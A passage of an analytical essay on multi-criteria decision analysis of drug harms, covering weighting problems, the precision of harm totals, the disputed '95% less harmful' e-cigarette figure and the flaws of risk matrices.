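The top of the American ranking depends less on the weights. Broman and colleagues found that fentanyl would stay first even if harm to users had no weight, and that the only change among the top seven would be crack moving ahead of methamphetamine. Fentanyl scored high on both harm to users and harm to others, so the balance between them hardly affects its place.

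### Why new items need new weights

A swing weight is valid only for a particular list, because the worst item on the list defines the size of the swing. An invented example shows what happens when a much worse item joins the list. Hazard A kills 1,000 people a year and costs £3 billion, while hazard B kills 200 and costs £10 billion. A panel scores deaths and costs in proportion, so A gets 100 for deaths and 30 for cost, and B gets 20 and 100. The panel considers the two swings equally bad and gives each a weight of 0.5, so A ranks above B by 65 to 60.

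Now the panel adds hazard C, which kills 10,000 people a year and costs £1 billion. C scores 100 for deaths, so A's score for deaths falls to 10 and B's to 2.

| Hazard | Total before C joins | Total with C, old weights | Total with C, new weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 65 | 20 | 12 |
| B | 60 | 51 | 11 |
| C | – | 55 | 92 |

With the old weights, B now scores far above A, although neither has changed. C scores only slightly above B, despite having ten times as many deaths as A. The old weights are wrong because 100 points for deaths used to stand for 1,000 deaths and now stand for 10,000, so the weight on deaths should have become ten times as large relative to the weight on cost. Weights of 10/11 for deaths and 1/11 for cost put A back above B and C far above both. The same problem would arise if someone added a catastrophic AI scenario to a list of drugs.

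Dodgson and colleagues offer a simpler remedy, which is to keep the old scores and weights and let the new item score more than 100. C would then score 1,000 for deaths and 505 in total. This is mathematically equivalent and shows clearly how far the new item lies outside the old range.

The real drug panels may have responded to range in this way. The British panel, whose list had no fentanyl, gave drug-specific mortality 40% of the weight of economic cost. The American panel, whose list included it, gave the two criteria equal weights of 8.1%. In theory, mortality's weight should rise when a much deadlier drug joins the list. But the Americans may also have cared more about overdose deaths, and the published weights aren't enough to separate the two explanations.

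Experiments suggest that people adjust weights too little when the range of outcomes changes. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements*, von Nitzsch and Weber (1993) found that their subjects changed the weights by less than the theory requires. On an index that is 0 if people ignore the range and 1 if they adjust fully, the average was 0.34, according to Monat (2009) in *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis*.

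The size of the bias depends on how people are asked for their weights. In *Range Sensitivity of Attribute Weights in Multiattribute Value Models*, Fischer (1995) compared three methods. Monat reports that the index was only 0.12 when subjects rated importance directly, 0.62 for swing weights, and between 0.63 and 0.78 when subjects said how much of one thing they would give up for another. This is a good reason to prefer swing weighting to plain ratings of importance, but swing weighting removes only part of the bias. One team that found the same problem with swing weights suspected that its subjects were expressing general attitudes to the criteria without really thinking about the specific amounts.

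Monat shows how this can lead to a bad choice. A buyer gives price a weight of 0.7, and fuel economy, performance and style 0.1 each. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The usual scaling gives the cheapest car 10 points for price and the most expensive 0. The cheapest car then beats the most expensive by 7.0 to 3.0, even though it saves only $200 and is worse in every other way. Fully adjusting for the narrow price range would cut the weight on price to about 0.18, and the most expensive car would win easily. If the buyer adjusted only as far as Fischer's subjects did with swing weights, the weight on price would be about 0.51, and the cheapest car would still win, by 5.07 to 4.94.

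Drug panels are partly protected from this error. A zero on their scale means no harm, so two drugs that are almost equally deadly get almost equal scores, whereas the car buyer's scale turned a difference of about 1% into the full ten points. But a panel can still give too much weight to a criterion on which even the worst drug does little harm. For example, panel members who care strongly about the environment might give environmental damage too much weight because they forget to ask how much damage drugs do to it.

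Monat's solution is to fix both ends of each scale in advance, at the best and worst values the decision-maker can realistically imagine, and then to use ordinary importance weights. New items would usually fit on the old scale. Dodgson and colleagues agree that fixed scales work better for new items, but note that they require extra judgments about where the ends should be and make the weights harder to set. The upper end is especially awkward for harms, because a scale for deaths that stops at the worst imaginable event would give nearly all familiar hazards only a fraction of a point.

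### When it is legitimate to add

Even with perfect weights, adding the scores makes sense only if how much one harm matters does not depend on how much of another harm is present. Decision analysts call this condition mutual preference independence.

Harms can meet this condition even if they tend to occur together. The condition allows a drug to cause both overdoses and burglaries, as long as an overdose is just as bad in a place with many burglaries as in a place with few. Dodgson and colleagues note that cars with better interiors usually cost more, but a buyer can judge the interior without knowing the price. Wine preferences don't meet the condition, because many people can't say which wine they would prefer until they know what they are going to eat.

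For two criteria, Morton gives an exact test, the Reidemeister condition, of whether a sum of weighted scores can represent a panel's views. Suppose that, in a country with little crime, a panel would accept 1,000 more burglaries to avoid ten deaths if deaths were rare, or to avoid eight if they were common. Suppose also that, in a country with a lot of crime, it would accept 1,500 more burglaries to avoid ten deaths if deaths were rare. To pass the test, it must also accept 1,500 more to avoid eight deaths if deaths were common. If it would not, the value of avoiding a death depends on the level of crime, and no set of scores and weights can produce such a sum.

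Health is a clear case where adding scores fails. Extra life is worth more if it is longer and if the person is in better health, but zero extra years are worth nothing, however good the health would have been. A weighted sum would still include points for health. Morton explains that health economists therefore multiply length of life by quality of life.

Caulkins and colleagues argue that drug rankings also violate the condition, because dependence makes a drug's other effects matter more. A substance that is both harmful and compelling can be a disaster. Water, which people feel compelled to drink but which does no damage, is not much of a drug problem, and neither is arsenic, a poison that nobody wants to take.

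If this condition is ignored, a harmless substance with the maximum score for dependence would get 5.7 points under the British weights, roughly the same as magic mushrooms. The criterion's definition makes the problem worse because it describes an urge to continue "despite adverse consequences". Scorers can't judge that urge without first considering those consequences, which the condition doesn't allow.

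A formula that multiplies dependence by damage would avoid the problem, and MCDA can include such terms. Caulkins and colleagues acknowledge this but doubt it would be practical, because people would find the extra judgments harder to make and interpret. Dodgson and colleagues think the plain sum is good enough for most government work. It probably distorts the top of the drug rankings very little, because heroin and crack are each addictive and destructive. The errors should be largest for drugs that are extreme in only one of these ways.

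### Who may set the weights

Caulkins and colleagues' main objection to the weights is political. They argue that the weights express values, however scientific the scores may be, and that the values of drug experts may differ from those of voters. Their example is that the panel gave drug-specific mortality 80% of the weight of drug-related mortality, which they say is a judgment about value and not about numbers of deaths. The two-to-one ratio between economic cost and drug-related mortality would have been a better example, because drug-specific and drug-related mortality both concern death, and the 80% may partly reflect how many years of life each swing represents.

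Defenders of expert scoring largely accept that the weights are judgments. Nutt and colleagues admit that no objective data can validate them, and Broman and colleagues write that weighting is "exclusively a matter of judgment". The ACMD expected different groups in society to weight the criteria differently. In 2010, Nutt and colleagues planned to test other weights with both experts and members of the public. In 2026, Broman and colleagues were still recommending a public consultation.

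Broman and colleagues also say that MCDA separates facts from values, but the published weights do so only in part. Each weight combines an estimate of how bad the worst drug is on its criterion with a judgment of how much that matters, and readers see only the combined figure. Someone who trusts the experts' estimates but rejects their values therefore cannot change only the values. Panels could solve this by publishing, next to each weight, a description of the worst case on that criterion, such as the number of deaths or the cost in pounds.

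Official guidance allows people other than experts to influence the weights. Dodgson and colleagues call the choice of whose preferences should count "ultimately political", and suggest that reflecting the informed preferences of people as a whole is often a sound aim. The Government Analysis Function's *An Introductory Guide to Multi-Criteria Decision Analysis (MCDA)*, written for British civil servants, puts weighting in the stage where analysts find out what stakeholders prefer.

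Giving every criterion the same weight, as the 2007 study did, is also a value judgment, so it doesn't avoid the dispute. With the 2010 criteria, it would mean that the damage done by the drug that harms the environment most matters as much as the early deaths caused by the deadliest drug. Equal weights also make the result depend on how finely the criteria are divided. Nine of the 16 criteria concern users, so users would get 56% of the weight, and splitting crime into theft and fraud would double the influence of crime. Nutt and colleagues noticed a similar effect when they compared their study with a Dutch one that had fewer social criteria. For that reason, they expected alcohol to rank higher and tobacco lower in their own study. The best argument for equal weights is that they are simple and prevent a panel from adjusting the weights to get the result it wants.

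A consensus weight can hide disagreement within the group. Dodgson and colleagues recommend that each member first write down a weight privately. The group then looks at the spread, and members with extreme views explain them. A smaller group, usually including the decision-maker, then settles the figure. If there is no agreement, the analysts should complete the analysis with two or more sets of weights, since people who disagree about weights may still agree about the ranking. The 2010 article gives only one set, so readers can't tell whether the members nearly agreed that economic cost outweighed mortality by two to one, or whether some of them would have reversed the ratio.

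In a public lecture, *An MCDA framework for evaluating and appraising government policy for psychoactive drugs*, Phillips (2017) defended such judgments by pointing to a correlation of 0.993 between the British and European totals. This is strong evidence that similar panels reach similar results. However, the two studies were not fully independent, and agreement among drug experts cannot show that voters would agree with them. Phillips raised a related doubt when he asked whether a later panel had a "reformist bias". That panel had judged strictly regulated legal markets to be the least harmful policy for alcohol and cannabis.

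The defenders' strongest practical argument is that published weights let critics check the result. Dodgson and colleagues describe how, in the 1980s, the US Department of Energy used MCDA to rank five possible sites for nuclear waste, then chose to investigate the sites ranked first, third and fifth. Because the ranking was on record, outsiders could see the discrepancy. The department faced 46 lawsuits and a congressional investigation, which supported the analysis but faulted the department's decision process. The calculations in this section are likewise possible because Nutt and colleagues published their weights and part-scores.

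A second defence is that the choice of weights often makes little difference. *Differences between users’ and addiction medicine experts’ harm and benefit assessments* reports that the order of the drugs hardly changed when researchers applied the European panel's weights to ratings from German addiction specialists and from drug users. Dodgson and colleagues explain that this is common because items that score high on one criterion tend to score high on others, so moving weight between those criteria has little effect. A stable ranking is therefore not evidence that the weights are right, and the stability may disappear when the items harm people in very different ways, as alcohol and crack do.

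The last defence is that people who refuse to state weights still use them. Replying to Caulkins and colleagues, Nutt argued that every decision to classify a drug already reduces its harms to a single point on a scale, and that politicians are used to working with such estimates (Medical Xpress, 2011). His first point is true of any law with a fixed set of classes. A minister who puts one drug in class A and another in class B has weighed their harms somehow, and nobody can inspect the weights. But voters can remove a minister, unlike a panel of experts.

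## What a single harm score leaves out and how precise it is

A drug's total could mislead even if everyone agreed on the weights. Critics of the British ranking have made five main objections. They say its totals combine a drug's danger to each user with its number of users, and harm from the drug with harm from its legal status. They also say the totals ignore benefits, average over very different ways of taking a drug, and don't show which policy would reduce the harm. In their 2010 article, Nutt and colleagues conceded the points about legal status, benefits and ways of use, but not the other two.

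### Danger to each user and number of users

Nutt and colleagues presented the mixture of harm per user and national totals as part of their design and did not list it as a limitation. Caulkins and colleagues describe the result as an awkward average of two different measures, and call hiding the role of prevalence this way "analytical malpractice".

In their example, tobacco has a total score of 26 and GHB has 19. On a ratio scale, this means tobacco does only about a third more harm in the United Kingdom than GHB, although it has about 170 times as many users. The panel scored harm to users per person, so tobacco's larger number of users could raise its total only through harm to others, where tobacco scored 17 and GHB scored 2.

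How common a drug is can't fully explain its place in the ranking. Peter Cohen, a Dutch drug researcher writing for the Transnational Institute in 2010, suspected a link between the two and noted that alcohol, the most common drug, came first. But heroin and crack, which few people use, came second and third, while cannabis, the most widely used illegal drug, came eighth.

Alcohol would probably still rank first if every harm were counted as a total across all users. Far more people drink than take heroin, so multiplying harm to users by the number of users would increase alcohol's lead. If every harm were instead counted per user, alcohol would probably lose first place, because it ranked only fourth for harm to users and owes much of its score for harm to others to the number of drinkers.

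### Harm from the drug and harm from the law

Illegal drugs do some of their damage because they are illegal. Caulkins and colleagues give the example of methamphetamine, which causes pollution when people make it in small, primitive laboratories. They argue that this problem would disappear if the drug were legal. The cost of police and prisons depends on the law as well as the drug.

The panel's definitions include effects of drug laws. Loss of tangibles covers imprisonment and criminal records, and economic cost covers police, prisons and customs. Crime, environmental damage and international damage depend partly on the black market. These five criteria carry 35% of the weight. Each also covers other damage, so 35% isn't the law's share of the harm. Nobody can tell from the score how many of heroin's 55 points would remain if pharmacies sold it.

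Banning a drug can also lower its score. The main purpose of a ban is to reduce use, so a drug may do little total harm because it is banned. Caulkins and colleagues therefore reject the argument that the law must be wrong whenever a legal drug does more total harm than an illegal one.

Nutt and colleagues agreed that an ideal model would separate the harm caused by drug use from the harm caused by the drug control system. They also warned that their results might not apply in countries with very different laws and attitudes. The American panel scored legal consequences as a separate criterion, which makes that part of the harm easier to see, but it still added that score to the total.

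### Benefits

The panel scored only harms. Nutt and colleagues conceded that all drugs have some benefits for their users, at least at first, since otherwise nobody would take them. Tolerance and withdrawal may reduce these benefits over time. Alcohol and tobacco also provide jobs and tax revenue, and the illegal drug trade provides incomes.

Caulkins and colleagues argue that alcohol is legal partly because lawmakers give weight to its pleasures but ignore the benefits users see in other drugs. They accept this uneven treatment as a political reality but think analysts should not build it into their methods. They also point out that benefits and harms are connected, since alcohol does so much harm to society partly because its users get a lot from it.

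Whether leaving out benefits matters depends on what the ranking is for. A list of drug harms can be accurate without including pleasure, just as a list of road deaths can be without including people's need to travel, but neither list is enough for deciding what to ban. Adding benefits would require more value judgments, such as how much enjoyment makes up for an early death and whether relieving a dependent user's withdrawal counts as a benefit.

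### Ways of use and combinations

Harold Kalant, a pharmacologist at the University of Toronto, doubted that anyone could usefully classify drugs without considering how people take them. In *Reply to the Commentaries* (2010), he noted that even countries as similar as the Nordic ones classify the same drug differently, and that a single country may treat different forms of one drug differently. The harm depends on who takes the drug and on how, how much, how often and in what circumstances they take it, and it can change quickly. Kalant suggested that the law could classify offences instead of drugs, because the definition of an offence can include these details.

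Cohen went further and called serious evaluation of drug harm "an illusion" unless the evaluators first agree on the users, the setting, the dose and the purity. This is too strong if it means an average score has no meaning. The British panel scored drugs relevant to the United Kingdom, and an average over the people who use a drug there is as meaningful as a national rate of road deaths, which covers both careful and drunk drivers. But the average describes one country at one time, and many users will be far from it.

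Drug combinations are harder to score. Caulkins and colleagues argue that if people predictably take mephedrone, a synthetic stimulant, with alcohol, its score should reflect that. Such cases are common. In the New Zealand survey by Wilkins and colleagues, 40% of the sample named more than one substance as responsible for their problems. If two drugs together kill someone who would have survived either one alone, there is no obviously right way to divide the death between them, and counting it in full for both would count it twice.

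One drug can also be the raw material for another. Powder cocaine scored 27 and crack scored 54, so a government that banned everything above 40 would ban crack and allow powder. But Caulkins and colleagues point out that crack is easy to make from powder, so the policy would in effect make crack widely available.

Nutt and colleagues listed drug combinations, routes of ingestion, patterns of use and context as topics for further work. They also said that their scores did not apply to prescribed drugs and that a low score did not mean a drug was harmless.

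### From total harm to policy

Van Amsterdam and colleagues, who organised the European panel, concluded from its ranking that drugs such as cannabis and ecstasy should have a lower priority, including a lower legal classification. Caulkins and colleagues object that such policy conclusions don't follow from a list of present harms.

The effect of a change in the law depends heavily on how many people already use the drug. Caulkins and colleagues note that a ban on LSD is fairly easy to enforce because the drug has few sellers and users. A new American ban on alcohol would affect tens of millions of drinkers and create a huge black market. The drug that does the most harm may therefore be one that a government should not ban.

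No single list of harms can suit every reform, because the order of the drugs can depend on which reform is under discussion. Caulkins and colleagues consider how American drug laws affect violence in Mexico, where criminals supply the US market. They argue that fully legalising cocaine in the United States would reduce this violence more than fully legalising cannabis would. But if the United States only decriminalised a drug and left its supply illegal, cannabis would be the better choice. Americans might grow more cannabis at home and buy less from Mexico, whereas decriminalising cocaine would increase demand for a product that criminals still supplied.

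Nutt replied that the ranking "ain't perfect but is nevertheless good enough to be useful", as reported in Medical Xpress' *Revisiting the David Nutt debate* (2011). Others defended it by comparing it with existing policy. Benedikt Fischer and Perry Kendall, two Canadian researchers, argued that drug policy ignored the evidence anyway, and that any country using the harm scales would make a "quantum leap of progress". Robin Room, an Australian researcher, wrote that national drug laws still followed outdated treaties from 1961 and 1971, and that the ranking had started a long-overdue debate.

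These are reasonable defences of the ranking as a criticism of present law, but they don't show that a government can use it to decide what to do instead. They are also more convincing for large differences in score than for differences of a few points. There is good reason to ask why British law puts LSD, with 7 points, in the same class as heroin, with 55.

### How precise the totals are

False precision means reporting a result more exactly than its inputs justify. Nutt and colleagues reported totals of 55 points for heroin and 54 for crack without margins of error, so readers can't tell whether heroin is slightly more harmful or the one-point difference is due to error.

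The published weights make a rough estimate possible. Suppose that each score on each criterion has an independent error with a standard deviation of 10 points, which means that about two thirds of the scores are within 10 points of the right value. The standard deviation of the error in a drug's total is then

10 × √(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + … + *w*₁₆²)

where the weights are fractions that add up to 1. The squares of the British weights add up to 0.0757, and the square root of this is 0.275, so the error in a total is about 2.8 points. It is much smaller than 10 because scores that are too high on some criteria partly cancel out scores that are too low on others. The difference between two drugs contains the errors of both totals, which makes its error √2 times as large, or about 3.9 points.

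Heroin's one-point lead over crack is a quarter of the error of about four points. If the errors follow a bell curve, there is about a 40% chance that crack is the more harmful of the two, so the lead is almost no evidence that heroin is worse. Alcohol's 17-point lead over heroin is more than four times the error, and chance alone would almost never produce it.

Only two of the 19 gaps between adjacent drugs in the 20-drug ranking are more than twice the error: the 17 points between alcohol and heroin, and the 21 points between crack and methamphetamine. The panel's scores therefore support putting alcohol first, heroin and crack together behind it, and the other 17 drugs below them. Among those 17, methamphetamine (33) is clearly above cannabis (20), but the order of cocaine (27), tobacco (26) and amphetamine (23) is close to guesswork.

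The error of 10 points is an assumption, but the main results don't depend much on it. With an error of 5 points per score, heroin's lead over crack would still be only about half the error in the difference. With an error of 20 points, alcohol's lead over heroin would still be more than twice the error in the difference. The error estimate is probably too high for drugs near the bottom of the list, because a panel that gives a drug 3 points for crime can't have overrated it by 10.

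The estimate may be much too optimistic in another way. Errors cancel out only if they are independent, and one mistaken belief about a drug can affect many of its scores. An expert who overestimates the number of heavy drinkers will probably overrate alcohol on crime, injury, family adversities and economic cost. Someone who has spent a career treating alcoholics may see alcohol as worse on every criterion. The table shows how the estimate changes if each score still has an error of 10 points but the errors for a given drug are correlated.

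| Errors for the same drug | Error in a total | Error in a difference | Chance that heroin is really worse than alcohol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent on all 16 criteria | 2.8 | 3.9 | Less than 0.01% |
| Identical on the seven criteria for harm to others, independent on the rest | 5.6 | 8.0 | 2% |
| Correlated at 0.5 across all 16 | 7.3 | 10.4 | 5% |
| Identical on all 16 criteria | 10.0 | 14.1 | 11% |

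Alcohol probably still ranks first in every row, but this is no longer close to certain in the last two. Errors in the scores for harm to others could remove its lead on their own only if alcohol were overrated by about 31 points on all seven of those criteria. That would be a large error, but nobody had checked those scores against outside data.

If the panel overrated every drug by the same amount on crime, the differences between the drugs would stay the same. Errors that change those differences do matter, and repeating the study wouldn't remove all of them. Averaging the results of several panels reduces the errors that vary from panel to panel, but if experts everywhere share a mistaken belief about alcohol, the average will still reflect it. Doubts about the weights add further uncertainty.

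### How e-cigarettes became "95% less harmful"

The best-known number from this method concerns nicotine. In July 2013 the Independent Scientific Committee on Drugs brought experts from several countries to London for a two-day workshop. *Estimating the Harms of Nicotine-Containing Products Using the MCDA Approach* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2014) describes how the panel scored 12 products, from cigarettes to nicotine patches, for their average harm worldwide. The panel used 14 of the 16 drug criteria, leaving out the two for mental impairment because there was little evidence that nicotine products cause it.

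Cigarettes scored 99.6 out of 100. Small cigars came second, with 67 in the article's text and 64 in its abstract, but the discrepancy doesn't affect any of the conclusions. Pipes scored about 22, water pipes 14 and snus, a Swedish oral tobacco, 5. E-cigarettes scored 4, and medicinal products such as patches about 2.

The number of users again affected the totals. Cigarettes and small cigars both scored 100 on three of the most important criteria for harm to users. Cigarettes had a much higher total because they also scored 100 for economic cost and for injury to others, and the panel considered worldwide use when scoring those two criteria.

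Nutt and colleagues acknowledged that the panel lacked "hard evidence" of harm for most products and most criteria. They also wrote that they had no formal criterion for choosing the experts, though they had taken care to include many disciplines. One panel member had been a consultant to an e-cigarette distributor, and another had worked for most of the companies interested in treating tobacco dependence. The journal's editors added a note about the second member's connection with a company linked to British American Tobacco.

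Two years later, Public Health England, a government health agency, adopted the figure as official advice. Its review *E-cigarettes* (2015) concluded that e-cigarettes were "around 95% safer than smoked tobacco". The BBC and other media repeated the figure without the panel's reservations.

The following week *The Lancet* attacked it in an editorial, which the Southeast Asia Tobacco Control Alliance reposted as *E-cigarettes: Public Health England's evidence-based confusion* (2015). The editorial traced the number to the panel's 4% and called this an "extraordinarily flimsy foundation" for the agency's main message. It objected to the lack of evidence, the choice of experts and their conflicts of interest. It also blamed the agency and its reviewers, Ann McNeill and Peter Hajek, for not mentioning the limitations the panel had stated. By the end of August, Public Health England had added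 a note from the reviewers on the evidence for the figure.

Eleven of the panel article's 12 authors replied in a letter, *E-cigarettes are less harmful than smoking* (Nutt, Phillips and colleagues, 2016). They argued that the lack of evidence concerned other products. Evidence about cigarettes was abundant, they wrote, and people had bought millions of e-cigarettes since 2006 with few signs of serious harm, which was itself evidence. Where data were missing, the panel had reasoned from what it knew. For example, it scored e-cigarettes higher than cigarettes for direct poisoning because someone could get at the nicotine liquid in the cartridge. They also wrote that the panel's experts had published over 300 relevant papers, and that open discussion had made it impossible for one biased member to have much influence.

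Experts' experience is a good guide to harms that appear quickly, such as poisoning, but a weak one to cancer and chronic lung disease, which can take decades to develop and account for much of the harm from cigarettes. In 2013, e-cigarettes had been on sale for only seven years. Open discussion can restrain one biased member, but it gives little protection against a belief that most of the group shares.

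The letter also explains that the 95% refers to harm to the user. The published scores are consistent with this. Harm to users carried 67% of the weight, and products other than cigarettes got almost no points for harm to others. If nearly all of e-cigarettes' 4 points came from harm to users, they did about 6% as much harm to their users as cigarettes did.

Nutt and colleagues prefer to say that smoking is 20 times more harmful to the user than vaping. A ratio shows the uncertainty better than a percentage does. If the true score for e-cigarettes were 2 instead of 4, smoking would be 50 times as harmful, and if it were 6, about 17 times. Expressed as percentages, vaping would be 98% or 94% less harmful than smoking, and those figures look almost the same. The letter calls the model's results "very robust" to imprecise data, which is believable for the claim that cigarettes are much worse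 than e-cigarettes, but not for the exact ratio.

### What later studies say about the figure

Later evidence supports the direction of the panel's judgment. *Electronic cigarettes for smoking cessation*, a 2025 review from the Cochrane network, which assesses medical evidence, found that people who vape have substantially lower levels of smoking-related toxicants in their bodies than people who smoke. The Office for Health Improvement and Disparities (2022), a successor to Public Health England, similarly concluded in a review that vaping poses "a small fraction of the risks of smoking" in the short and medium term, but is not risk-free. It added that researchers need to study people who have vaped for more than 12 months.

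There is less evidence about actual disease. *How effective are electronic cigarettes for reducing respiratory and cardiovascular risk*, a systematic review from 2020, compared former smokers who had switched to e-cigarettes with people who still smoked. Those who switched had about 40% lower odds of respiratory problems and no difference in cardiovascular ones. These results are far from the panel's 95%, but they don't refute it, because the studies were few and had important weaknesses, and people who switch still carry the damage from their years of smoking.

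According to VCU News' *An often-made claim that e-cigarettes are 95% safer is not valid*, Thomas Eissenberg of Virginia Commonwealth University and colleagues called the figure a "factoid" in a 2020 editorial. They argued that devices and liquids had changed since 2013, that evidence of potential harm had accumulated, that more people were vaping, and that vaping was associated with later smoking. The first two points are good reasons to doubt an old estimate of harm to each user. The other two concern total harm, which could rise even if the 95% figure were correct.

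*Quantifying population-level health benefits and harms of e-cigarette use*, a 2018 simulation for the United States, assumed that e-cigarettes were 95% less harmful than cigarettes, an assumption it described as optimistic. It still estimated that e-cigarette use in 2014 would lead to the loss of 1.5 million years of life. In the model, e-cigarettes helped about 2,000 extra smokers to quit for good, but led 168,000 young people who had never smoked to start and eventually smoke every day. The result depends on whether, and how much, vaping causes young people to take up smoking. It also depends on the estimate of extra quitters, which is very uncertain and ranged from 43,000 fewer to 46,000 more.

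Wilson, Summers and colleagues tried to replace the panel's judgment with a calculation that combined measurements of toxicants in people's bodies with earlier estimates of the health loss from smoking. They withdrew their result in *Correction* (2022) because they had decided that the data and assumptions were too problematic to give a valid number.

*Comparative effects of alternate tobacco products and traditional tobacco smoking*, a review article from 2025, still repeats the 95% figure as the "current best estimate", twelve years after the workshop. Yet *Trends in Harm Perceptions of E-Cigarettes vs Cigarettes Among Adults Who Smoke* reports that only 35% of more than 28,000 adult smokers surveyed in England between 2014 and 2023 thought e-cigarettes were less harmful than cigarettes. Another 37% thought they were equally harmful, and 13% thought they were more harmful. In September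 2026, two tobacco researchers corrected the Irish prime minister, Micheál Martin, for calling vapes "nearly worse" than cigarettes, according to Clearing the Air's *Researchers challenge Irish PM’s vaping claim*.

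## How risk matrices work and where they mislead

The drug and nicotine panels mostly judged harm that was already happening. Governments also have to compare emergencies that may never happen, such as a dam collapse, a pandemic or an attack on the power grid. Many governments use a risk matrix, a chart that plots each emergency's likelihood against its impact.

### Building a five-by-five matrix

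The designer of a risk matrix first divides likelihood and impact into bands. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2025* (2025), a public list of possible emergencies, uses five likelihood bands: below 0.2%, 0.2–1%, 1–5%, 5–25% and above 25%. Its bands for deaths, one measure of impact, are 1–8, 9–40, 41–200, 201–1,000 and over 1,000. On both scales, each boundary is five times the previous one.

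A matrix with five bands on each axis has 25 cells, and each cell needs a priority. The usual method is to multiply the two band numbers and colour each cell by the product, for example red for 15 or more, yellow for 5 to 12 and green for less than 5. The table applies this method to the British bands, though the products and colours are only an illustration.

| Deaths | 1: below 0.2% | 2: 0.2–1% | 3: 1–5% | 4: 5–25% | 5: above 25% |
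|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5: over 1,000 | 5 | 10 | 15 | 20 | 25 |
| 4: 201–1,000 | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 20 |
| 3: 41–200 | 3 | 6 | 9 | 12 | 15 |
| 2: 9–40 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| 1: 1–8 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |

Local planners use similar grids. Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers one English county, has the same likelihood bands and four priority levels, from low to critical.

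Band numbers are ordinal, so multiplying them can put hazards in the wrong order. Suppose one hazard has a 50% chance of killing three people and another has a 0.5% chance of killing 90. The expected deaths are 1.5 for the first and 0.45 for the second. But the second gets a higher score on the matrix. It is in likelihood band 2 and impact band 3, which gives 6, while the first is in likelihood band 5 and impact band 1, which gives 5.

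Adding the band numbers would work better here. Each step up on either axis multiplies expected deaths by about five, so the sum roughly tracks expected deaths. The sums are 6 and 5, which is the right order.

Products also understate how far apart hazards are. The bottom left cell has a product of 1 and the top right cell has a product of 25. A 0.1% chance of three deaths belongs in the bottom left cell and a 50% chance of 2,000 deaths belongs in the top right, but the expected deaths from the second hazard are more than 300,000 times higher.

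### How a band edge reverses an order

Some ranking errors remain no matter how the designer numbers or colours the cells. Suppose a matrix divides likelihood at 1% a year and impact at 100 and 1,000 deaths. Hazard A has a 0.9% chance each year of killing 900 people, and hazard B has a 1.1% chance of killing 110. Both fall in the same impact band, but B falls in the higher likelihood band. B therefore ranks above A, although A's expected death toll is 8.1 a year and B's is about 1.2.

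The matrix magnifies a difference of 0.2 percentage points but does not reflect a difference of 790 deaths. Someone who especially fears large disasters would object even more, since A is also the larger disaster.

Narrower bands reduce the problem but do not remove it. The British bands would put A's 900 deaths in impact band 4 and B's 110 in band 3. If the same percentages applied to the register's assessment period, A would be in likelihood band 2 and B in band 3. Multiplying the band numbers would give A 8 and B 9, so B would still rank higher, and adding them would give both 6. A single cell also covers a wide range. A hazard with a 0.2% chance of 201 deaths shares a cell with one that has a 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, although the second has about 25 times as many expected deaths.

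### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

In 2008 the risk analyst Tony Cox examined such errors mathematically in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*. One finding, listed in Talbot's (2018) practitioner's guide to matrices, is poor resolution: a typical matrix may correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. Many pairs share a rating. Many others have different ratings, but their cells cover overlapping ranges of risk, so the hazard with the lower rating may be the greater risk.

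Cox then worked out what a matrix must look like to avoid at least the worst mistakes. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox’s risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains the argument, which defines risk as probability multiplied by impact and sets three conditions that a matrix must meet.

The first, weak consistency, requires every hazard in a red cell to be a greater risk than every hazard in a green cell. Red and green cells can therefore never share an edge. If hazard A's cell were green and hazard B's were red, A would still be the greater risk, and a similar pair exists along any edge between two cells. Red also can't appear in the left column or the bottom row. The left column includes chances arbitrarily close to zero, so some hazards in it are negligible however many people they would kill. A consistent matrix therefore needs at least three colours.

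The second condition, betweenness, is that a small rise in both likelihood and impact should not move a hazard straight from green to red. No two-by-two matrix can meet it.

The third condition is consistent colouring: equal risks should get the same colour. No matrix can fully achieve this. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, a 2% chance of 500 and a 10% chance of 100 are equal risks. They lie on a curve when probability is plotted against deaths, but a matrix's cells have straight edges. Cox therefore applied this condition only to red and green.

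Together, the conditions require the whole left column and bottom row to be green, and they rule out red in the second column from the left and the second row from the bottom. A three-by-three matrix with three colours therefore has only one permissible pattern, with five green cells, three yellow and one red. In a five-by-five matrix, at least nine cells must be green, and red can appear only in the nine cells at the top right.

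The colours suggested above break these rules in two corners, where the product is 5 and the cell is yellow instead of green. The top left corner matters more. In 2025 the British government placed a civil nuclear accident there, with a likelihood below 0.2% and catastrophic impact, and few emergency planners would want to colour such a risk green.

Their reluctance is reasonable, because Cox's proof assumes that the impact scale has an upper limit, and the register's highest band has none. A 0.1% chance of ten million deaths (10,000 expected deaths) would share the top left cell with a 0.1% chance of 1,100 deaths (about one expected death). It also means ten times as many expected deaths as a 50% chance of 2,000 deaths, which falls in the supposedly worst cell of the matrix. Neither green nor red is right for the top left cell when it covers such different risks. A designer who wants to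 include extreme catastrophes needs more bands at the top of the impact scale and the bottom of the likelihood scale.

### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox also showed that a matrix can be "worse than useless", ranking hazards less accurately than a coin toss would. This can happen when likelihood and impact are negatively correlated, so that likelier hazards tend to be milder.

Suppose a firm uses a two-by-two matrix that divides likelihood at 50% and cost at £50 million. It rates a hazard high if both are above those thresholds, medium if one is, and low if neither is. For each of the firm's hazards, the likelihood in per cent and the cost in millions of pounds add up to 75.

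| Hazard | Likelihood | Cost | Expected cost | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent and cheap | 60% | £15 million | £9 million | Medium |
| In between | 40% | £35 million | £14 million | Low |
| Rare and expensive | 15% | £60 million | £9 million | Medium |

The firm rates the worst of the three hazards lowest. Any hazard above one of the two lines has an expected cost below £12.5 million, and any hazard below both lines has an expected cost between £12.5 million and about £14 million. So whenever two hazards get different ratings, the firm ranks them in the wrong order, whereas a coin toss would be right half the time.

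This example is extreme because the hazards lie exactly on one line. A weaker negative correlation does less damage, but Eight to Late points out that some negative correlation is common. Small floods, for instance, happen more often than large ones. But in the 2025 British matrix, the correlation between likelihood and impact scores is close to zero, so this failure is not a good reason to reject that matrix.

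### How the choice of scale changes the ranking

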